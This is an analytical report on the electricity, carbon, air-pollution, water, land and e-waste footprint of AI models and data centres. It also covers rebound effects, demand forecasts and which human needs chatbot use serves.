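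Storing the KV cache between steps avoids much of the repeated work. It also makes token counts a poor guide to energy, since reusing a token's saved results takes far less work than processing a new token. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares three systems that repair software. Of the three, HyperAgent handled the fewest tokens in total but used the most energy, probably partly because it reused the fewest saved tokens.

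Few measurements exist for whole agent tasks. The 150 Wh that the TokWatt database lists for a coding task rests on a single estimate. Bahi and colleagues reviewed published data, without making new measurements, and concluded that agents can use ten to several thousand times as much energy as a single answer, depending on the number of calls. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, says that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. That range looks too high for a single reasoning reply, given the Michigan average of 25 times. It fits video, where one clip took between 7 and 322 Wh in the same tests, and it is plausible for long agent tasks.

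| Task | Energy in Wh | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reply from the smallest Llama 3.1 | 0.03 | chips measured, then doubled |
| Ordinary conversation, Michigan average | 0.05 | chips only, measured |
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | whole service, measured |
| Problem solving with reasoning, Michigan average | 1.3 | chips only, measured |
| Reply from the largest Llama 3.1 | 1.9 | chips measured, then doubled |
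| Short video clip | 7 to 322 | chips only, measured |
| Coding agent task | 150 | single estimate in the TokWatt database |

The evidence is thinnest for the tasks that use the most electricity.

### Why a typical figure misleads a large institution

Garland and Heneghan calculated how this spread affects an institution's estimates of its electricity use. They modelled six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four designs resembling recent large open models. The median request uses 0.297 Wh, close to the figures Google and OpenAI have published, although Garland and Heneghan did not fit their model to those figures. The mean is 0.797 Wh. General chat averages 0.26 Wh and deep problem solving 5.5 Wh, and the most energy-intensive 1% of requests account for 23% of the electricity.

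In the model's scenario for current use at an Australian university with 20,000 students, people send 17.2 million messages a year. Multiplying that number by the median energy per message gives 5.1 MWh, but the modelled total is 17.3 MWh, or 3.4 times as much. Most of the gap comes from using the median, when calculating a total requires the mean. The rest comes from background requests by agents, automatic code suggestions and assistants inside other programs, which bring the total to 19.4 million requests, some of them with long documents.

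In a scenario for 2030, most of the electricity goes to work that users don't see. Agents account for 78% and general chat for about 2%. People send 64.6 million messages, but the models receive 140 million requests. The total is 287 MWh, 15 times what an administrator would get by multiplying the number of messages by the median energy use. Multiplying the number of requests by the mean would still give only 39% of the total, because agents' requests are longer than the ones people type.

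The direction of this result is hard to dispute, but the exact factors depend on assumptions that nobody has checked against a university's records, such as how often a message triggers an agent and how much text the agent reads. For current use, the middle 90% of the simulated totals runs from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. The 2030 case is a stress test that assumes today's efficiency. A 17-fold improvement in efficiency would keep the total at its present level. The amounts are small for an organisation of this size. By Ostrovsky's figure for household use, 17.3 MWh would supply fewer than two American homes for a year, and 287 MWh would supply about 27. A university that relied on the typical figure would therefore badly misestimate its AI electricity use, but its estimate of total electricity use would not be far off.

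For a country or a grid operator, the same mistake matters more.

### What short prompts add up to

The economist John Q reports in *AI Electricity use* (2026) that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in June 2026. Garland and Heneghan cite 2025 records that imply each user sent about 26 messages a week. Together, these figures imply about 3.3 billion prompts a day. At 0.24 Wh each, the prompts would use 800 MWh a day, or 0.29 TWh a year.

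All the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. The prompts would account for 0.06% of that, and ten times as many for less than 1%. The IEA also estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, which is also under 1% of the 2025 total.

The electricity used by short chatbot prompts is therefore trivial, but AI's total use is not, and short prompts account for little of it. Multiplying the 0.29 TWh by Garland and Heneghan's factor of 3.4 gives about 1 TWh. Doubling that to include research and training, in line with the rough split in OpenAI's computing in 2025, gives about 2 TWh. Even several companies each using that much would account for less than half of the electricity used in AI data centres.

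John Q's estimate starts from OpenAI's accounts instead. The company spent about $8 billion in 2025 on the data centres that run its models for customers. If a quarter of that went on electricity at 10 cents per kWh, it bought 20 TWh. That would average 16 Wh for each of the 1.2 trillion prompts a year in the calculation above, nearly 70 times Google's median. The quarter is a guess, and chips are the other large expense. If electricity made up a twentieth of the cost, the total would be 4 TWh and the average 3.3 Wh. The spending also covers requests that businesses send through their own software, which the count of ChatGPT messages leaves out. Both estimates could therefore be roughly right, but narrowing the gap between them would require data that OpenAI hasn't published.

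### Data centre totals and AI's share

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and their consumption had grown by 12% a year over the previous five years, according to IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Consumption rose by 17% to 485 TWh in 2025. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* compares this with 3% growth in total electricity demand. Consumption in AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

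The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3% of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today. It expects consumption by AI-focused centres to triple in the five years to 2030. *The IEA Weighs in* (2026) points out that the 950 TWh projection is close to the 945 TWh in the agency's previous report.

These totals include computing unrelated to language models, such as storing photographs, streaming films and running banks' systems. The IEA's summary of its 2026 report gives no figure in TWh for the AI-focused centres, but a range can be estimated from its growth rates. In 2025, total consumption rose by 70 TWh and consumption by AI-focused centres rose by 50%. If the other data centres' consumption didn't grow at all, the AI-focused ones accounted for the whole increase and went from 140 to 210 TWh. If the others grew by 5%, the AI-focused centres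 reached about 164 TWh. If the others kept up the 12% average of the preceding years, the AI-focused centres reached about 80 TWh.

That puts AI-focused centres at between a sixth and two-fifths of the total in 2025. The low end is less likely, because the 12% average already included the early growth of AI. The calculation is also sensitive to rounding in the published growth rates.

Even an exact figure for these buildings wouldn't show how much electricity language models use. Companies also run language models in ordinary data centres, and they use AI chips to rank advertisements, recommend videos and generate images. Training and experiments use a large part of the rest. No company publishes enough detail for outsiders to separate the electricity used to answer people from other uses.

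### Demand as a product

A simple identity helps to show why the total can rise while each answer gets cheaper:

total demand = users × tasks per user × energy per task

The IEA reports that the main model providers tripled their active users in a year, and that the energy used for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. With a tenfold fall and no other changes, electricity consumption would have dropped to three-tenths of its earlier level. Instead, consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The number of tasks per user would have had to grow fivefold to account for the difference.

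The tasks themselves probably grew, since people are unlikely to request five times as many letters and summaries each. The energy per task is the number of tokens per task multiplied by the energy per token. Engineers have been cutting the energy per token, while reasoning and agents have been raising the number of tokens. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, because AI-focused centres also train models, but the university scenarios follow the same pattern. Between the current case and the one for 2030, the number of messages grows by a factor of 3.8 and the energy per message by 4.4, from 1 Wh to 4.4 Wh, which raises the total 17-fold. A forecast based only on the number of users would miss most of that increase.

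### The rebound effect

Some of this growth may be a rebound from the gains in efficiency, because a task that takes less energy usually costs less. Economists express the rebound as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

Halving the energy per task of a service that uses 10 GWh a year should save 5 GWh. If people respond by using it more and the total comes to 8 GWh, the actual saving is 2 GWh. The other 3 GWh is 60% of the expected saving, so the rebound is 60%. If the total reaches 12 GWh, the rebound is 140%, and the service uses more energy than before the improvement. A rebound above 100% is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

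Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the idea to AI. They object to the forecast by Patterson's team that training's footprint would shrink, and argue that efficiency alone can't guarantee a smaller total footprint because companies have reasons to use each saving for more computing. Their main evidence is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million graphics chips in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although the chips had become more efficient. They also point out that data centres' average PUE has fallen while their energy use has risen. They find the effect outside data centres too, for instance when people replace working phones to get new AI features.

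*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) explains that a direct rebound needs both an efficiency gain and elastic demand, meaning demand that grows readily when the price falls. The paper argues that demand for reasoning AI is unusually elastic. Older computing jobs had a natural end, such as a finished payroll, whereas a reasoning model can almost always use more computation to look for a better answer.

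How much an efficiency gain increases use also depends on how far it lowers the cost of an answer. If electricity makes up a quarter of that cost, as John Q assumes, a chip that needs half the power but sells for the same price lowers the cost by only an eighth. Use would have to double in response to that small cut to cancel the saving. Better software can halve the time an answer takes on the chip, which halves both the electricity and the hardware cost and makes a doubling of use far more plausible. Most of the 33-fold fall that Google reports came from software improvements of this kind.

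Many chatbot users pay nothing, so lower costs affect them through the company's decisions rather than through prices. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) describes how cheaper AI spreads into search engines, office programs and phones, with each addition looking marginal to the firm that makes it. A search engine can afford to write a summary above every page of results because each summary is cheap, though the person searching may not have asked for one.

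### What would prove a rebound

All this makes some rebound very likely. The figures that Luccioni and colleagues cite don't show how large it is, because sales of efficient chips could also have risen for other reasons. ChatGPT introduced millions of people to the technology, models became able to do more, and investors paid for data centres ahead of demand.

The IEA's growth rates are consistent with either a partial rebound or one larger than the expected saving, depending on how much AI use would have grown without efficiency gains. Suppose AI-focused centres used 1 unit of electricity in the first year and 1.5 in the second, while efficiency improved tenfold. If the number of users would have tripled anyway, the centres would have used 3 units without the improvement and were expected to use 0.3 with it. They actually saved 1.5 units out of an expected 2.7, a rebound of 44%. Total electricity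 use rose, but it was half what it would have been without the improvement. If instead the new users came only because AI had become cheap, and consumption would otherwise have stayed at 1, the expected saving was 0.9 units. Consumption rose by 0.5, so the rebound was 156%.

To choose between them, a researcher would need to see how use changes when only the price changes. A provider could cut the price of one model for a random half of its business customers and compare the tokens each half used over the following months. It could also introduce a more efficient version in some countries before others, while keeping quality, speed and usage limits the same. If a 1% fall in price raised use by more than 1%, and the price fell by the same percentage as the energy used per token, efficiency would be increasing total energy use. The researcher would also have to check that the extra requests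 were new rather than moved from a competitor. The companies hold the data for such a study, and Luccioni and colleagues call on them for more detailed figures. They describe an overall increase as "highly plausible", which is more cautious than their title suggests.

The extent to which efficiency increases demand probably differs between uses. Suppose a coding task that takes 150 Wh today had needed 33 times as much, about 5 kWh. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity would have cost 50 cents. A firm whose programmer saved an afternoon would still have paid that, along with a much larger bill for chip time, so efficiency didn't create much of that demand. Rebound is more likely for a summary that nobody requested, because it is worth so little to each person that it is only worth producing at a very low cost.

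### Whether the projected demand will arrive

Luccioni and colleagues note that projections from the dot-com boom of the early 2000s overestimated how much electricity computing would use, partly because they used poor data and left out improvements in data centres. They add that AI won't necessarily follow the same course.

John Q expects that much of the planned expansion will never happen, for financial reasons. On this estimate, generative AI used about 1% of American electricity in 2025 and will use about 2% by 2030, which is far too little to justify what investors have paid. A company worth a trillion dollars needs profits of around $30 billion a year. At a 30% margin, that means costs of about $70 billion, roughly ten times what OpenAI spent on answering its customers. Including the other large AI companies raises the multiple to about 50, and the electricity to half of current American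 demand. John Q considers that impossible, and infers that the valuations are wrong and that the data centres planned to support them won't be built. John Q also believes that most people use free versions and few would pay much more.

The argument is stronger against the companies' plans than against the official projections. For data centres to use 950 TWh by 2030, their electricity use needs to grow by about 14% a year, less than it did in 2025. For use by AI-focused centres to triple, it needs to grow by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. The IEA expects some announced projects to fail, and reports a shortage of memory chips that it expects to last at least until the end of 2027. Of the American data centre projects that plan their own gas plants, only about a fifth have started clearing land or building. The agency also says that growth depends on investors' confidence, because the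 largest technology companies can no longer pay for everything from their own funds.

The claim that customers won't pay more already looks doubtful. According to the IEA, the main providers' revenue rose fivefold in the year that their users tripled, so revenue per user, counting businesses, rose by about two-thirds. One of John Q's readers replied that agents can run for days and that only the customer's budget limits how much they use. John Q answered that agents' errors build up when nobody checks the steps. The main uncertainty in the forecasts is now whether businesses will pay for long agent tasks. The IEA thinks rapid uptake could push electricity demand after 2030 well above its central projection.

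Forecasts that are too high can also do harm. John Q warns that if utilities build power stations for data centres that never open, most of those stations will burn gas, and they will hinder the move to cleaner electricity after the boom ends.

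## From electricity to carbon, air pollution, water use and waste

One kilowatt-hour is enough for about 700 of the tenant's letters, or for six or seven coding tasks by an agent. The damage from generating that electricity depends on its source, because a coal plant, a gas turbine and a dam harm different things. Making the chips that use it also causes damage.

### Carbon on clean and dirty grids

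Carbon emissions equal the electricity used times the carbon intensity of the grid. In Switzerland, which runs mainly on dams and nuclear plants, a kilowatt-hour emits 37 grams of CO2e, according to Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report. They put Indonesia, which burns mostly coal, 62% above the world average, or at about 680 grams. A 150 Wh coding task run on the same machines therefore emits under 6 grams in Switzerland and just over 100 grams in Indonesia, about 18 times as much. Bahi and colleagues call location a "first-order environmental variable" for this reason.

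These figures are location-based, meaning they use the mix of power plants on the local grid. Companies often publish a market-based figure instead, which also accounts for the clean electricity they have bought. In a power purchase agreement, for example, a company agrees to buy a wind farm's output for years. It can then count that output as its own, although the electricity flows into the grid like any other.

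The two methods give very different results for Google. Patterson and colleagues' figures for the Iowa data centre are 478 grams per kWh (location-based) and 80 grams per kWh (market-based). Elsworth and colleagues report market-based emissions of 0.03 grams per median Gemini prompt, including a share for making the hardware. At Aczel and colleagues' American average of about 350 grams per kWh, the prompt's 0.24 Wh of electricity alone would emit 0.08 grams.

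A market-based figure deserves more trust when the company's purchases match its electricity use in place and time, as Google's do in Iowa. With looser matching, a solar farm in Texas can cover, on paper, a data centre in Virginia that runs all night on gas. The figure also deserves less trust if the developer would have built the solar farm without the contract. Data centre companies have signed renewable contracts equivalent to almost half of the sector's electricity use, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the IEA by Spencer and Singh (2026). If all of those contracts count, the sector's emissions are little more than half of what the location-based method gives.

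### Average and marginal electricity

Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear plants and half from gas plants that emit 490 grams per kWh. Ignoring the small emissions from the nuclear half, the average is 245 grams. But the nuclear plants already run at full capacity, so when a new data centre connects, the gas plants burn more fuel to supply it. Emissions from this extra electricity, which analysts call marginal emissions, are 490 grams per kWh. On a grid with wind farms, the marginal figure could be close to zero on a windy night when there is more power than the grid can use.

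The average figure is suitable for dividing a year's emissions among everyone who used the grid. Life-cycle analysts call this an attributional approach, and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) uses it to assess the speech model Moshi. The marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether to build a data centre or where to run a job, because it estimates how much the decision would change emissions.

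A data centre runs for decades, so it also affects which power plants utilities build and which they keep open. Aczel and colleagues cite the coal-fired Clover Power Station in Virginia, whose owners have postponed its closure until 2045 as demand from data centres grows. Globally, however, the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that renewables will meet half of the growth in data centres' demand, with gas and nuclear power each adding about 175 TWh by 2035. It puts data centres' emissions at 180 million tonnes in 2024 and 300 million in 2035. Divided by their electricity use, that is 434 grams per kWh in 2024 and 250 in 2035, so the projection depends on grids becoming much cleaner. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* raised the 2035 figure to about 350 million tonnes, or 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

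### Fine particles and ozone

Burning fuel also releases pollutants that harm the people who breathe them. The most dangerous are fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, called PM2.5, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Power plants emit some of these particles directly. Others form downwind, when sulphur dioxide from coal and nitrogen oxides from any hot flame react with ammonia, much of which comes from farms. Nitrogen oxides also help form ozone in summer sunlight, though in winter they tend to destroy it.

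To trace the harm back to data centres, researchers have to work out which power plants ran harder because of them, where the pollution went, and how many people breathed it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, did this for the electricity American data centres took from the grid in 2023, by linking a model of the power system to a model of atmospheric chemistry and movement. Fossil-fuel plants supplied most of the electricity. The annual average concentration of fine particles rose by 0.02 to 0.08 micrograms per cubic metre, and by up to about 0.2 in the worst places. Chen and colleagues attribute 513 premature deaths that year to the particles and another 137 to ozone.

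A rough calculation gives a similar number of deaths from the particles. About 3 million people die in the United States each year, and long-term health studies typically find that one extra microgram of fine particles raises the death rate by around 0.6%. An average increase of 0.03 micrograms would cause about 540 deaths. The published range of 469 to 557 still looks narrow for such a long chain of models, and probably leaves out much of the uncertainty about which power plants responded.

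The effect was strongest in the Midwest, where coal plants met much of the extra demand and the air contains plenty of ammonia. Many of the deaths occurred far from the data centres, because power lines let distant plants meet the demand and the wind carries their pollution further.

These deaths come from all data centre computing, of which AI was a small part in 2023. American data centres used about 170 TWh that year, according to the IEA's figures, so the 650 deaths amount to roughly four per TWh. At that rate, the 0.29 TWh that a year of short ChatGPT prompts might use would cause about one death.

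Chen and colleagues left out electricity that data centres generate themselves, such as that from xAI's turbines in Memphis. Natural gas contains almost no sulphur, but the turbines emit nitrogen oxides and may be much closer to homes than large power stations are. The omission will matter more as on-site plants become more common. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To keep the supply reliable, developers have to install 30 to 70% more capacity than they need. If the IEA's range refers to installed capacity and a third of it is kept in reserve, the turbines would supply about 90 to 160 TWh a year, or 9 to 17% of data centres' projected use.

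### Two estimates of the water behind a prompt

Withdrawal is the water a site takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part that doesn't return, usually because it evaporates. A power station that runs river water past its condensers and puts it back warmer withdraws a lot but consumes little. A data centre's cooling tower consumes most of what it withdraws, because it cools by evaporating water.

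Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt is for water consumption. Li and colleagues, in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2025), estimated that GPT-3 consumed 500 millilitres for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. That is roughly 40 to 190 times Google's figure.

Much of the gap comes from different energy figures. Li and colleagues assumed about 4 Wh per response, based on an early statement by OpenAI. That is 17 times the 0.24 Wh that Google measured. Li and colleagues also counted the water that power plants consume, while Google counted only cooling. Power plants accounted for most of the water in their estimate for training GPT-3, which was 5.4 million litres for 1,287 MWh, or 4.2 litres per kWh. Cooling took just over half a litre per kWh. Google's figure works out at 1.1 litres per kWh, all for cooling. At 4 Wh and 4.2 litres per kWh, a response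 takes about 17 millilitres, well inside Li and colleagues' range, which reflects differences in climate and power supply between sites.

Google's figure is therefore a better guide to the energy of a current prompt, but it leaves out most of the water. The missing water is hard to add because estimates of how much is used to generate a kilowatt-hour differ tenfold. The IEA put data centres' water consumption at about 560 billion litres in 2023, two-thirds of it for generating electricity, a quarter for cooling and the rest for making chips. That implies about 1 litre per kWh for generation, while Aczel and colleagues' totals imply nearly 10.

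| Source of the rate for power generation | Litres per kWh generated | Gemini prompt, including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| None, cooling only | 0 | 0.26 ml |
| IEA, world | 1 | 0.5 ml |
| Li and colleagues, United States | 3.7 | 1.1 ml |
| Aczel and colleagues, world | 9.9 | 2.6 ml |

Hydropower probably explains most of the spread in these rates. A reservoir loses water to evaporation whether or not anyone uses its electricity, and it often supplies farms and towns as well, so analysts disagree about how much of the loss to assign to each kilowatt-hour. The lower rates are more useful for deciding whether to send another prompt, because the prompt doesn't make any reservoir evaporate faster. Even the highest rate works out to about half a teaspoon of water per prompt.

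### Water forecasts for 2030

Forecasts of data centres' total water use differ for the same reasons. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports a forecast by the research firm Rystad Energy that covers only cooling. Rystad expects consumption to rise from 222 billion litres in 2025 to 644 billion in 2030, or to 388 billion if operators try aggressively to save water.

The IEA's projection also covers power generation and chip factories. Secondary accounts give it as either 1,200 billion or 12,000 billion litres in 2030. The lower number is almost certainly right. On the IEA's figures, data centres consumed about 1.5 litres per kWh in 2023. The lower number works out to 1.3 litres per kWh in 2030 and the higher number to nearly 13, and no plausible change in cooling or power plants could raise the rate eightfold in seven years. Aczel and colleagues' total for 2030, 9,300 billion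 litres, is closer to the higher number only because they count much more water per kilowatt-hour from the start.

Forecasts of water use at single sites can also be far too low. Aczel and colleagues report that Microsoft's data centres at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million litres in 2021, a year of severe drought. Earlier estimates were 12 to 20 million litres. That much water may be hard to replace when it comes from one local supply during a drought, whereas a few billion litres spread over the world's rivers would go unnoticed.

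### Carbon, water and land together

Aczel and colleagues designed their report to measure more than carbon. They estimate the electricity that a model, a task or the whole sector uses, then multiply it by the carbon, water and land footprints of each kilowatt-hour. Their world averages per kilowatt-hour are about 420 grams of CO2e, 10 litres of water and 155 square centimetres of land, a quarter of a sheet of A4 paper. The land figure covers power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction.

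For all data centres in 2025, one study calculates a total of 448 TWh of electricity, 189 million tonnes of CO2e, 4.5 trillion litres of water and 6,900 square kilometres of land. It attributes about a fifth of the electricity to AI. For 2030, the totals are 945 TWh, 399 million tonnes, 9.3 trillion litres and 14,500 square kilometres.

Reducing one of the three footprints often increases another. Replacing coal with bioenergy, which comes from crops, wood or waste, cuts carbon by 72% on average, but it takes more than 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land. The table shows the same trade-off across countries for one kilowatt-hour. Its values are calculated from the percentages by which Aczel and colleagues place each country above or below the world average.

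| Grid | Carbon, grams of CO2e | Water, litres |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 40 to 50 | 21 |
| Brazil | 97 | 29 |
| United States | 350 | 3 to 6 |
| World average | 420 | 10 |

A company that moved its computing from the United States to Brazil would cut its carbon footprint by more than 70% but increase its water footprint at least fivefold. It is harder to say whether this would harm anyone, because the totals don't account for how scarce water and land are in each place. Water that evaporates from a full reservoir in a wet region may harm nobody. The report counts the land between wind turbines as a large land footprint, but farmers can still use it.

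The carbon total for 2030 is also probably too high, because Aczel and colleagues calculate it with today's carbon intensities. Their 399 million tonnes exceeds the roughly 350 million that the IEA projects for 2035, when data centres will use more electricity. Some of the report's comparisons also make the totals seem worse than they are. It equates the water used in 2030 with the domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, but it allows each person a bare minimum of 20 litres a day. Much of the water counted for data centres probably evaporates from reservoirs or goes into growing energy crops, and was never available to households.

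### Making and replacing the hardware

Aczel and colleagues' totals cover only electricity. A server also has an embodied impact, which comes from mining the metals, making the chips, assembling and transporting the machine, and disposing of it. Nvidia estimates that making one baseboard with eight H100 chips emits 1,312 kg of CO2e, or 164 kg per chip.

A chip that runs all year uses about 7,900 kWh at the 0.9 kWh per chip-hour that Léobet and colleagues metered in France. On the world-average grid, that electricity emits 3.3 tonnes of CO2e, so emissions from using the chip exceed those from making it in less than three weeks. On the French grid, which emits 22 grams per kWh, this takes eleven months. Including emissions from making the rest of the server and constructing the building would lengthen both periods. As grids get cleaner, total emissions fall and manufacturing accounts for a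 larger share of them.

The same figures show when replacing a chip saves carbon. Suppose a new chip does the same work with half the electricity, and making it emits as much carbon as making the old one did. The electricity it saves offsets those emissions in about five weeks on the world-average grid and in nearly two years on the French grid. But if the owner gives the new chip twice as much work, it uses as much electricity as the old one, and the emissions from making it add to total emissions.

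López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, studied this choice for a single server like one a university laboratory might own. They measured the power it drew while training an image-recognition model with graphics cards from five generations, then compared six years of possible upgrades in three places. The benefit of an upgrade depended on the location, how much the owner used the machine, and whether the comparison counted carbon, water or minerals. The impact of running extra work on new hardware could outweigh the savings. Better software settings alone made training four times as efficient on the same card, though a company that already tunes its software would gain much less.

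Carbon figures also leave out much of the harm from mining and manufacturing. *From Cradle to Cloud* (Lambert and Luccioni, 2026), a review of research on AI's footprint, finds that manufacturing often accounts for most of a system's mineral depletion and toxic pollution, even where electricity causes most of its carbon emissions. The supply of raw materials can also be a problem. China refines about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in advanced chips and power electronics, and the IEA estimates that data centres could need over 10% of today's supply by 2030.

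### Two forecasts of electronic waste

In *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence*, Wang and colleagues (2024) projected that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of discarded equipment from 2020 to 2030. Alex de Vries-Gao (2026) expects AI servers to produce 131,000 to 225,000 tonnes a year by 2030. The ranges differ partly because only the second is annual.

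The rest comes from assumptions about growth. If annual waste doubled every year until it reached de Vries-Gao's upper figure, the total up to 2030 would be about 450,000 tonnes, well under half of Wang and colleagues' lowest estimate. In their fastest-growing scenario, waste reaches 2.5 million tonnes in 2030 alone. Aczel and colleagues repeat that number as the amount AI "could generate" each year.

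The figure of 2.5 million tonnes of waste in one year is very hard to believe. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, according to its manufacturer, or about 16 kg per chip. At that weight, the figure would mean throwing away about 150 million chips. Running them would have taken more electricity than the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. De Vries-Gao's range corresponds to 8 to 14 million chips, which would use a far more plausible 60 to 110 TWh a year.

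The amount of waste also depends heavily on how long operators keep their servers, because the machines discarded in any year are those bought one lifetime earlier. If purchases double annually, keeping servers for five years instead of three cuts each year's waste to a quarter. The machines still become waste eventually, but the delay leaves more time to reuse them and build recycling plants. Wang and colleagues estimate that longer lifetimes, reuse and recycling could reduce the waste by 16 to 86%.

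Weight is a poor measure of the harm from discarded servers. They may contain lead, mercury and cadmium, which can poison soil and water if a recycler burns or dumps the parts, but do little damage if a well-run plant recovers the metals.

### Stages that few studies measure

Lambert and Luccioni divided the life of an AI system into eight stages and checked which stages were analysed in each of 61 papers and reports published between 2019 and 2025. A single work could count towards several stages.

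| Stage | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Making the hardware | 20 |
| Building and equipping data centres | 25 |
| Collecting and preparing training data | 5 |
| Experiments before the final training run | 8 |
| Final training run | 31 |
| Adapting the model after training | 0 |
| Answering users | 36 |
| Disposing of the hardware | 8 |

The figure of 25 overstates how well the works cover data centres. Most of those 25 only multiply the computers' electricity by PUE, and only a few estimate the emissions from the building's concrete, steel and cooling equipment. Of all 61 works, 36 report energy, 27 report greenhouse gases and only 10 report water. Seven assess several kinds of environmental harm together.

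Even the carbon figures are often weak. Lambert and Luccioni found that many researchers multiply a chip's rated power by its running time and then by the average carbon intensity of electricity in a region or country. Such an estimate can be very inaccurate for a data centre that has its own gas turbines or is on an unusually clean part of the grid. They recommend measuring electricity use directly and publishing the assumptions and raw data with the result.

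The missing stages vary in importance. Disposal usually adds only a few per cent to the hardware's carbon emissions, though it matters far more for toxic pollution. Preparing data can use very little electricity, as it did for Lucie, or about as much as the final training runs, as it did for Olmo 3. Lambert and Luccioni suggest that leaving out experiments could understate the total "by several orders of magnitude", but for Olmo 3 the error would have been a factor of six or seven.

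The Olmo 3 measurements also cover adaptation after training, a stage for which the review found no data. None of the leading developers has published a figure for that stage.

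## Which needs the models serve and how the benefit is measured

A person needs something if going without it would cause serious harm, whether or not they want it. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes needs insulin even if they have never heard of it. People can also want things they don't need, because what they want depends on their beliefs and feelings.

Economists mostly measure benefit by what people want, so they value a service at what its users would pay for it, or what they would accept to give it up. They don't have to judge other people's choices, and they can add up the dollar value of every use, from a tax question to a limerick. The drawback is that what people would pay depends on how much money they have.

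The other account measures benefit by how well people can meet their needs. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough argue that everyone needs physical health and autonomy, because nobody can take part in the life of any society without them. From these they derive eleven more specific needs, including housing, health care, education, economic security and close relationships. The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef lists nine needs, among them understanding, affection, participation and leisure. He holds that needs are the same everywhere, while the "satisfiers" people use to meet them vary by time and place. Some are "pseudo-satisfiers", which give only a false sense of meeting the need. The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum looks at what people are able to do and be, so by its measure a chatbot that drafts excellent letters does little for someone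 who can't read them.

Suppose the tenant with the broken heating would pay $5 for the letter, which is all they can spare, and a wealthier user would pay $50 for a comic birthday poem. Measured by willingness to pay, the poem is worth ten times as much as the letter. Doyal and Gough would put the letter first because a cold home endangers health, even if the tenant had got used to the cold and would pay nothing.

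The needs account gives a more convincing ranking here, but it doesn't establish how many birthday poems are worth one letter, and somebody has to decide what counts as serious harm. The benefit also depends on what people could have done without the chatbot, since nobody needs a chatbot as such. If a tenant could have got the same letter from a free advice office, the benefit is only the time saved, because the tenant could have got a warm flat either way.

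### What people ask chatbots for

The largest study of conversations covers about 1.5 million, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of use by July 2025. A model classified each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The economist David Deming, a co-author, calls this classification "an art rather than a science".

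The table sorts the larger topics, and one small but much-debated one, by the needs they could serve. The shares come from the study, but matching topics to needs is a rough judgement.

| Topic | Share of messages | Need it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and teaching | 10.2% | education |
| Health, fitness, beauty and self-care | 5.7% | health, in part |
| Translation | 4.5% | income, participation or none |
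| Computer programming | 4.2% | income |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | close relationships |
| Looking up specific information | 18.3% | any or none |
| Editing or criticising a text | 10.6% | any or none |
| Personal writing and messages | 8.0% | any or none |

The first five topics make up about a quarter of all messages. The last three make up more than a third, but their labels give almost no information about the needs behind the messages. For example, the tenant's complaint and the birthday poem could both count as personal writing.

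Knowing whether a message is for work doesn't show which need it serves either. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) classified what people take away from conversations with Claude. Of the plans and strategies, 44% were for work and 49% were personal. Of the translations, 42% were for work and 44% were personal, and a translated text might be a hospital form or a song lyric. In health, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) separates general questions, such as how a medicine works, from questions about a person's own symptoms, but people often ask general questions because they are worried about their own symptoms.

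For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. Personal use accounted for 55 to 64% in every country. Health and wellness made up 17% of conversations in Brazil and 10% in India. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, and questions about religion were prominent there and in Nigeria. Many conversations served several needs at once. One Brazilian user pasted in a verse of scripture, then described a religious role that illness was making hard to fulfil. A classifier could reasonably file that conversation under religion, health or emotional support.

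The donors were online gig workers, two-thirds of them men, so the shares don't describe whole countries. Other samples are skewed differently. OpenAI's usage data leave out company accounts and its coding tool, so they probably understate technical work, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public archive of chats that users agreed to share, and finds that practical guidance makes up under 8% of non-work conversations. Claude is used more for work, although according to Anthropic's March report, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on its website between November 2025 and February 2026.

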